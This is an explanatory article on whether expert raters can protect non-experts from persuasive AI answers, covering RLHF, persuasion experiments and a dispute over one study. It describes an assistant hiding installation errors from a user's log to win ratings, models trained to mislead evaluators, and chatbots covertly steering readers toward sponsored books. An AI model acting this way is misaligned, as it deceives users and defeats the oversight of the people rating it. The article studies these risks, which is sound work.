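# Can expert evaluators protect non-experts from persuasive AI outputs?

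## Who judges AI outputs, and how could an expert's judgement protect anyone else?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluent answers to questions on almost any subject. Companies train them on people's judgements of those answers, public websites rank them by popular vote, customers choose among them, and nurses and accountants decide every day whether to rely on what they produce. Anyone who makes one of these judgements is an evaluator of the AI.

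Many people who evaluate AI replies cannot check them, because people mostly ask questions when they don't know the answer. If they prefer whichever reply sounds better, and their preferences influence training or sales, companies may end up making persuasive assistants even though everyone wanted accurate ones. Some evaluators can check the replies, and their judgements might help keep the assistant accurate for everyone else. That depends on how their judgements affect the replies other people receive.

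### Two answers about a painkiller

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her father, who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, can take ibuprofen for a week for a sore back. The assistant could answer plainly that he probably shouldn't without asking a pharmacist, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys in some people, especially older ones. It could add that paracetamol is usually safer, though that depends on his health.

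Another possible answer is a fluent yes, with the reasoning that lisinopril relaxes the blood vessels and ibuprofen blocks the enzymes behind pain, so the two medicines work on separate systems, and with the assurance that a week of ibuprofen with food will soon have him moving comfortably.

The fluent answer is wrong because ibuprofen blocks enzymes that help keep blood flowing through the kidneys, where lisinopril also acts. But the answer's certainty and neat, half-true explanation make it easy to like. These are examples of persuasive framing, which is wording, tone, selection or emphasis that raises approval of an output without making it more accurate.

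### How a preference becomes a training signal

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to text about an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn this program into an assistant by training it on examples of questions with good answers, and then on people's preferences. The later step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

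RLHF begins with a model writing two answers to the same question and a rater picking the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but Lambert notes that the researchers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training on it. A pharmacist's confident preference would then count the same as a layperson's weak one.

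The developers then fit a reward model, a second program that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of answers A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting infers the rewards from the raters' choices. If 70 raters in 100 pick the fluent answer about ibuprofen, the gap that best fits their choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points in its favour. In practice, the program adjusts its scores to minimise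 the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

The formula has no term for correctness. Lambert points out that the data doesn't record correctness either, since the "chosen" answer is only the one a rater preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, and no human rater needs to read the new answers. The reward model is used in place of the raters, even on subjects they never saw, so if they preferred confident medical advice, the assistant can end up being rewarded for confidence in general.

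RLHF is only part of modern training. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward correctness directly. They also use AI systems in place of people to supply preferences. Developers have not made public how much of the newest models' preference data comes from humans, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Human judgement matters most for questions like the one about ibuprofen, which have a correct answer that a computer cannot easily check.

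### The people whose judgements count

Paid raters supply much of the preference data. Developers typically buy it from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with detailed written instructions and weekly deliveries. Outsiders learn little about who does the rating, and even academic papers report it incompletely. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers often reported how researchers recruited raters and what expertise the raters had, but often left out training, pay and how far the raters agreed with one another. These gaps were worst in studies that evaluated models.

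Subject experts do a growing share of this work. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades medical answers through Mercor, which hires professionals on behalf of AI laboratories. Mercor's experts score answers against a rubric that they write with others in their field. Chiao told CNN that she steps in when an answer could mislead or alarm a patient. A reader who liked the answer but lacked her training would miss many such cases.

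Expert judgement like hers is expensive. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report in Dagens PS, gives Mercor's average pay as $111 an hour, against $31 for AI trainers in general. Both figures come from Mercor. Its chief executive also claims that laboratories want three to four times as much as he can supply. He has an interest in making his product sound scarce, but the pay gap also suggests that it is.

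Ordinary users judge AI outputs without pay. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies shown side by side. Depending on the company, those clicks are used for training or only to compare versions. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, deliberately compare models. They type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote, and the votes are combined into a leaderboard. Arena claims that its visitors' preferences have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release, and it shares some of the data with those companies. It also argues that unpaid voters are better motivated than hired ones and include experts whom no labelling firm could recruit. That may be true of some voters, but a vote doesn't show that the voter checked either answer.

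Arena now offers a separate ranking based on prompts from expert contributors, and other rankings by occupation. Who votes does seem to matter. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 side-by-side comparisons at Scale, a data company, and found that people's professions strongly shape which models they prefer. These differences don't establish that any profession judges more accurately than others.

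Users and Arena voters grade replies to their own questions, while paid raters may not. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should both ask a question and grade the reply, because someone who has just revealed an opinion is vulnerable to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

Finally, some professionals act on AI outputs, such as a manager who approves AI-written code or a clinic administrator who sends out an AI-drafted leaflet. Their judgements may never be used to train a model, but they determine whether an error does harm. A professional who lacks the knowledge or time to check the work is a non-expert overseer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

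### An early warning

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a post on a forum for AI safety research, was an early account of how training on human feedback might go wrong without anyone intending it. A developer can train a system to persuade by asking people whether it persuaded them, but training it to explain things correctly requires experts in the subject to check the explanations. Feedback from non-expert customers is easier to collect, but relying on it will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and confirm their misconceptions. Barnes expected assistants to earn their best ratings on contentious topics by arguing well for the user's existing view and presenting a weak version of the other side.

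She estimated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. At Mercor's present average of $111 an hour, the same money would buy about 5.4 million, with no extra time allowed for checking.

The post is an argument from incentives and contains no experiment. Barnes called her own probabilities "very made-up", thought the evidence for the power of existing persuasion techniques was mixed, and guessed that the whole danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from more standard failures to control advanced AI. The point about cost holds even if those doubts are justified. But it assumes that there are experts to consult, and a reader commented that in philosophy nobody has settled what a correct explanation would be.

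### Knowing the subject and discounting the tone

Evaluators differ in their expertise and, separately, in how easily a fluent answer persuades them. An expert evaluator knows enough about the subject to check an output on its merits. A careful evaluator (economists say "sophisticated") discounts persuasive presentation, whereas a credulous (or "naive") one is swayed by it.

A careful reader with no medical knowledge can compare the two answers about ibuprofen without being swayed by the confident tone of one. But telling which is right takes knowledge, so unless she looks the matter up, she is close to guessing. A low false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct, doesn't by itself show good judgement either. Someone who rejects every confident answer will accept few wrong ones, but will also reject many right ones.

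Experts can also judge carelessly. A pharmacist who has a minute for each answer may go by tone, as a non-expert might, and rating work can create that time pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a pseudonymous communications specialist who rated outputs for a leading laboratory and saw the client sharply cut the time for each task and withhold pay when she ran over. One worker's account can't show how common this practice is. But a developer who hires experts and gives them too little time to use their knowledge may get judgements closer to those of non-experts.

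Discounting presentation is also not obviously right. UK AISI observes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and crispness. This often works with human advisers, because people who know a subject tend to talk about it differently from people who don't. UK AISI's agenda treats whether AI outputs contain similar signals as an open question. One reason to doubt that they do is that training for approval can reward a trustworthy tone whether or not the content deserves trust.

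### Three routes from the expert to everyone else

The pharmacist could protect the woman through the training labels. She marks the plain answer as better, the reward model is trained on her choice along with everyone else's, and the finished assistant gives the plain answer to people who have never met a pharmacist. For this to work, her labels have to carry enough weight against those of raters who liked the fluent answer, and the standard formula gives her no extra weight for knowing more. The reward model also has to learn the right thing from her choice. It might learn that some painkillers interact with blood pressure drugs, or merely that hedged answers are preferred, and rewarding hedging would make the assistant vaguer everywhere without making it better informed. Developers could hire only experts, at the prices above, or give some raters more weight. UK AISI asks whether weighting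 by the raters' own confidence would help. That depends on the confident raters being right, and many people would feel sure about the fluent answer.

Experts can also protect non-experts through **the market**. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant, its pharmacists find the ibuprofen mistake, and the hospital threatens to buy elsewhere. If the supplier sells everyone the same model and corrects it, the woman benefits without ever hearing about the complaint. This is spillover protection, in which credulous users are safer because the supplier must satisfy careful users with the same product. It requires customers who notice errors, which is hard when a bad answer does its damage slowly or harms only some of the people who follow it. Those customers must also be important enough to the supplier and have a more accurate rival to switch to. Finally, the product must be the same for everyone.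 An assistant that can tell a pharmacist's question from a daughter's could give each the answer she will approve of. Economists have long studied informed parties who choose what to reveal to whom, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* proposes using their models for AI.

Or the expert could give **direct help**, by advising the woman or by criticising the fluent answer where she can read the criticism. An AI system might do the criticising. UK AISI considers assistants that help raters with their task, and debates in which one copy of a strong model attacks the other's argument before a human judge. Better labels and market pressure can protect the woman without her doing anything, but direct help works only if it reaches her before her father takes the tablets and she gives it the right amount of trust. She gains nothing from good advice she ignores, but following all advice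 would leave her exposed to the next persuasive adviser. She must now choose between two confident sources, one of them correct, and to choose well she has to judge the criticism better than she judged the answer.

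## How does persuasive presentation mislead a non-expert?

The woman who asked about ibuprofen starts with a rough idea of how risky painkillers are and revises it based on the fluent answer, whose pharmacology she can't check. Persuasive framing can mislead her at both steps, because the wording can shift the belief she starts from and the choice of facts can make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

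### Wording and the starting belief

Economists' usual models of persuasion leave out tone. In Bayesian persuasion models, an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a rational receiver, who starts with a fixed belief, updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the sender's signal, and then acts. A warm yes and a grudging yes have the same effect if they are equally good evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to these models by letting the wording set the receiver's starting belief.

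Write μ_c(ω) for the probability that a receiver who has met wording c gives to ω, a possible state of the world. Write π(s | ω) for the probability that the sender gives signal s when ω is the true state. Once the receiver has seen s, the probability she gives to ω becomes

μ_c(ω | s) = μ_c(ω) π(s | ω) / Σ μ_c(ω′) π(s | ω′),

where the sum runs over every possible state ω′. Wording enters only through μ_c. Everything else is ordinary rational updating, so a receiver can reason perfectly from the signal and still end up wrong because of where she began.

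Suppose the two possible states are that a week of ibuprofen is safe or unsafe for the father, and the signal is the assistant's yes, which it gives 90% of the time when the tablets are safe and 30% of the time when they are not. A yes is three times as likely if the tablets are safe, so it triples the odds that they are. If plain wording leaves the woman at even odds, the yes takes her to 3 to 1, or 75%. If confident wording first raises her to 80%, or 4 to 1, the same yes takes her to 12 to 1, or 92%. If she wants to be 90% sure before giving her father the tablets, she will hold off after the plain wording and go ahead after the confident wording, even though the yes is equally strong evidence in both cases.

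Her decision flips at a starting belief of 75%, so a nudge from 74% to 76% changes what she does, while a larger one from 50% to 70% does not. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are a general feature when the signal is fixed and the sender can change only the wording. These jumps make the best wording hard to find, because a small error in predicting the reader's reaction can lose the sender the entire benefit. The problem is easier for a sender who can also adjust the signal. The researchers tried this with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote sales pitches for an estate agent and a clothing brand and predicted how readers would respond. Human readers moved in the predicted direction, but less strongly and less consistently than the model predicted.

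In these terms, a careful reader is someone whose starting belief barely moves with the wording. An expert also has her own knowledge as an extra signal. If the confident wording and the yes leave a pharmacist 92% sure that the tablets are safe, and she knows something about kidneys that is 50 times as likely to be true when they are unsafe as when they are safe, her confidence falls to 19%. Knowledge that strong outweighs the framing, but real experts may or may not use what they know this well.

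In the model, the woman knows how often the assistant answers yes when it shouldn't. Hardly any user has this advantage with any assistant.

### Selecting true facts

The fluent answer also misled by omission. Its facts about each medicine were true, but it left out the kidneys.

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this kind of selection as a search problem. A sender with a stock of facts must decide whether some selection from them would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a target level. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that a fast method for persuasion would also quickly solve exact cover, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. In exact cover, the solver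 must choose among overlapping groups so that every item appears exactly once.

Choosing which facts to present is difficult because the effect of each fact depends on the others. Learning that ibuprofen blocks certain enzymes is reassuring beside one fact and alarming beside another, so a sender can't find the most persuasive selection by scoring each fact separately. There are about a million possible selections from 20 facts and about a trillion from 40.

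A reader can easily see that the facts in a finished argument support its conclusion, but it is hard for her to find the selection of facts that would support the opposite conclusion. Wojtowicz offers this as a reason why people are open to persuasion even when every relevant fact is public. The kidney warning is in any pharmacy leaflet, but she has no reason to look for it if the argument already seems complete.

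A non-expert is worse off when the persuader is a machine, because software can draft and test far more selections of facts than a person can. The theorem applies to machines too, so they have no known way to find a persuasive selection quickly in every case. But a machine only needs to search better than the reader does, and Wojtowicz notes that many cases are easy. When the facts are independent measurements, for instance, cherry-picking means keeping the high ones. The receiver in his model also updates on the facts she is given without asking why the sender chose them. A careful reader would ask, but she still wouldn't learn from asking that the missing fact was about kidneys.

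### Changing opinions and choices

Some persuasion experiments measure whether people change an opinion, such as their view of a government policy, or a choice, such as what to buy. These experiments show how strong persuasion can be and whether people notice it, but the opinions and choices they measure have no correct answer. An evaluator who grades or approves an AI's output is judging whether it is correct, so only experiments on judgements of correctness bear directly on oversight.

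*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on opinions. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours each preparing. AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

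The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

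At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener who spent all of it checking 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each and no time left to read anything. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation, and the slowed AI also differed in pace and length, so Hackenburg and colleagues can't be sure that the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

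One of their measures comes close to a judgement of correctness. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-check found inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

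The effect on opinion mostly wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring about oversight than about politics, because a rater submits her judgement straight away and a company can train on it even if she later changes her mind.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

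A shopping experiment gives a better idea of whether people can tell that they are being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

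Few participants noticed that the chatbot was promoting books. The researchers asked them whether anything had been promoted and, if so, which books. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9% with the openly persuasive chatbot and 9.5% with a chatbot told to hide its intent. With the second chatbot, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. Most of the difficulty was in suspecting any promotion. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but they were right about 80% of the books they named.

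Telling people about the sponsorship gave them limited protection. A fourth group of chatbot users read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. Detection rose to 35.1%, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without the warning. That difference was not statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues had planned the sample size to detect a difference of about ten points, so they may have missed a modest benefit. Even with disclosure, people chose sponsored books far more often than they did with a neutral chatbot. The researchers suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. This would make sense, since the label marks the product but does not show which sentences are the sales pitch.

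The chatbots used facts selectively, much as Wojtowicz describes, and seldom made things up. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but making the alternatives less appealing best predicted a sale. They did this by attaching caveats to the alternatives or describing them flatly in a sentence or two. A reader who checked the description of the sponsored book would have found little wrong with it.

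It is hard to say that anyone was harmed. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so many may have suited their readers well. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their books fell by only about 5 percentage points.

### Changing which answer people think is right

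*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion toward both correct and incorrect quiz answers. The first experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid extra for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They told quiz takers that the advice "may or may not be helpful" and forbade them to look anything up.

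Participants chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5% of questions, and the answer human persuaders argued for on 59.9%. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories, so it has a separate baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Steered towards the right answer | Steered towards the wrong answer |
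|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

The experiment that tested DeepSeek included no human persuaders. On the question types that both experiments used, DeepSeek did better than the earlier experiment's human persuaders only at misleading people.

People accepted wrong answers (false positives) 46% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35% of the time when a human did. People working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Those given advice had money at stake and had been warned that the advice might be bad.

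The same skill raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer, which is the clearest benefit of persuasion in any of these experiments. Accuracy fell by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one. If those effects held steady, Claude would make people more accurate overall as long as it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek the figure would be about 68%. The effects probably wouldn't hold steady, though, because people would trust a more reliable adviser more and would then find its rare mistakes harder to reject.

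A user benefits from being right more often on average, but an overseer, such as the pharmacist who checks the assistant's answers for a hospital, is there to catch the AI's errors. She doesn't need the assistant's help to approve correct answers, and persuasion makes her worse at catching wrong ones, even if it makes her right more often on average.

Quiz takers became more sceptical as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall. Liu and colleagues attribute some of this to moments when a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Overall agreement with Claude was 72.6% before such a moment and 60.5% after. People evidently trust an adviser less after catching it in an error. But these quiz takers caught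 the error because they already knew the answer, and a non-expert overseer will catch fewer errors this way.

It isn't clear what made Claude persuasive. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Those words statistically accounted for part of its advantage, but the analysis was exploratory and they may reflect something else about its style. In the policy conversations, the AI used fewer such words than its human counterparts and was still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help, but an AI can apparently persuade without it if it supplies enough claims.

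In both of those experiments, the AI was instructed to win. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which a model makes a prediction and explains it in good faith. Its 320 participants saw facts about a person and judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Along with the facts, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

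None of the researchers' three preregistered hypotheses held as stated. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy hardly differed between the groups. They expected confidence to become a poorer guide to accuracy, but found no evidence that it did. They also expected people to follow the AI more often as its explanations became more persuasive. People did follow it more often when it gave an explanation, but the increase was largest with neutral explanations and smaller with extreme ones, which may have sounded too much like advertising.

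So an explanation doesn't need to be pushy to win agreement. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that the extra agreement didn't improve accuracy because much of it was with wrong predictions. People who saw explanations were therefore worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones than people who saw only the predictions. This analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The participants' task was also easier than much real oversight, because they could see the facts for themselves and got feedback within seconds, while the woman with the two answers about ibuprofen has neither advantage.

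### Changing how people rate an answer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the oldest of these experiments, and the one closest to a paid rater's job. Crowd workers marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models of the time. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then worked out how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who looked only at overall scores could easily have missed them.

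To test tone, the researchers generated 1,500 new outputs, giving the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers again marked the errors. The instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth.

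Crowd workers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. The gap between their marks and the researchers' was smaller for cautious text. Complex language had no such effect on the errors they reported, so a confident tone seems to have mattered more.

Crowd workers also thought that the uncertain-sounding outputs contained more factual errors than the models' normal ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the uncertain-sounding outputs had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters who mistake caution for error accept assertive mistakes and mark down cautious answers that contain no errors. The plain answer about ibuprofen, with its "probably" and its advice to ask a pharmacist, is the kind they would mark down.

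These results call for caution. The "experts" were the paper's three authors, who knew what they were testing and had no special knowledge of most of the topics. Their main advantage over the crowd was that they took more care, which suggests that an ordinary reader could have caught some of the missed errors. The models are also long obsolete, and raters may find newer models' mistakes easier or harder to spot.

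Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). This could mean that raters reward tone, or just that better answers tend to sound more assertive. But a reward model fitted to these scores couldn't separate tone from quality. It would learn to score assertive answers higher, and raters tend to miss the factual errors that might have corrected this.

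## Does training on human approval teach a model to persuade?

When raters miss confident mistakes, training on their approval rewards a model both for making fewer mistakes and for making them harder to notice. Researchers can prove when making mistakes harder to notice wins more approval, but only experiments can show how often training has this effect, and the experimental evidence so far is weaker than the proofs.

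### When the rater sees only part of the work

When an assistant searches the web or runs commands, the person rating it sees mainly what the assistant reports. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF favours in this situation. In one example, an assistant that installs software can keep error messages out of the log that the user reads.

Suppose the installation fails half the time, whatever the assistant does. A success is worth 10 points to the user. A failure is worth 0 if she sees the error message and −4 if she doesn't, because she will lose time working out what went wrong. When she rates the assistant, she values a log with an error message at 0 because she knows the installation failed. A clean log could mean a success or a hidden failure. If she thinks 90% of clean logs are successes, she values one at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6 points.

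| Assistant | Average value to the user | Average value as she rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Hides errors | 3.0 | 8.6 |

Training on her ratings favours the assistant that hides errors, although it serves her worse. Even if she realised that half of the clean logs hid failures, she would value a clean log at 3 points, more than the 0 for an honest error message. She would prefer the error message only if she thought that more than 71% of clean logs hid failures. To rate accurately, she would need to know which assistant produced the log, since a clean log from one that never hides errors is worth the full 10 points. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how each assistant behaved would give accurate feedback, but they call this case unrealistic.

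To define what goes wrong, write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) for the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part of it. Her overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

**Deceptive inflation** means that the assistant makes itself look better than it is by raising the average of E⁺. In the example, hiding errors raises it from 0 to 6.3 points. **Overjustification** means that the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression, which lowers the average of E⁻. Suppose the assistant followed each successful installation with a long log proving that every step had worked, and reading the log took time worth one point to the user. The success would then be worth 9 points instead of 10, but the rater would no longer doubt it, so she would value it at 9 instead of 8.6.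 Training would therefore favour the long log.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the assistant that looks best to the rater isn't the one that is best for her. Averaged over everything an assistant does, its apparent value minus its true value equals E⁺ minus E⁻. This difference is larger for the assistant that looks best than for the truly best one, because its apparent value is at least as high and its true value is lower. The assistant that looks best must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both.

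The theorem describes where training would end up with unlimited comparisons and a perfect search for the highest reward. It doesn't estimate how close real training comes to that result, and the problem doesn't arise when the behavior that looks best to raters is also the best. Lang and colleagues also assume that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, which they consider generous to real raters. They show that a developer who knew those beliefs could correct the reward to account for them. This correction can recover the raters' true values, but in some cases those values remain ambiguous however much feedback the raters give.

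The same reasoning applies to a rater who sees a whole answer but can't tell whether it is true, like the woman reading about ibuprofen. A pharmacist's rating would be closer to the answer's true value than hers. But a pharmacist would be no better than she is at noticing an error message that never appeared on the screen.

### A test on human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval teaches a model to persuade. They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

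The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is very roughly 3,700 words or a quarter of an hour's reading. The 35 evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, so they lacked time more than ability. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

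For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes collected by Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It imitated them fairly well. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, and the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

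Training raised approval in all three setups but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

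The false positive rates cover the same questions before and after training, all of which the model got wrong both times. After training, the rates were higher by as much as 24.1 percentage points on reading and by 18.3 on programming.

The evaluators were still trying. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. A few gullible evaluators can't explain the result either, because 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors with the trained model.

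Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because its arguments were contradictory or used invented evidence unrelated to the answer. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the untrained model's mistake.

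Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. With this reward, correctness improved and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flaws in the other rewards made the models more misleading, and that reinforcement learning alone would not have done so.

A developer might not notice the change. The researchers tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the researchers' own programming model.

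### Mistakes in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check arguments against it. The model being trained received only the first 480 or so tokens of the passage because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified about 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question.

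A model in that position can learn to sound right, even though it can rarely learn which answers are correct. The models that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

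The critics reran only the training part of one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both the reward model and the model being trained the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

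It isn't clear which of these changes mattered most. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text wasn't enough to cause the pattern on its own, although they attribute the pattern entirely to it. Their definition of the problem also requires accuracy to fall, which excludes a model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed near chance, even though that model could have become more persuasive. No human evaluators judged the new model's arguments, so the rerun can't show whether people would have accepted more of its wrong answers.

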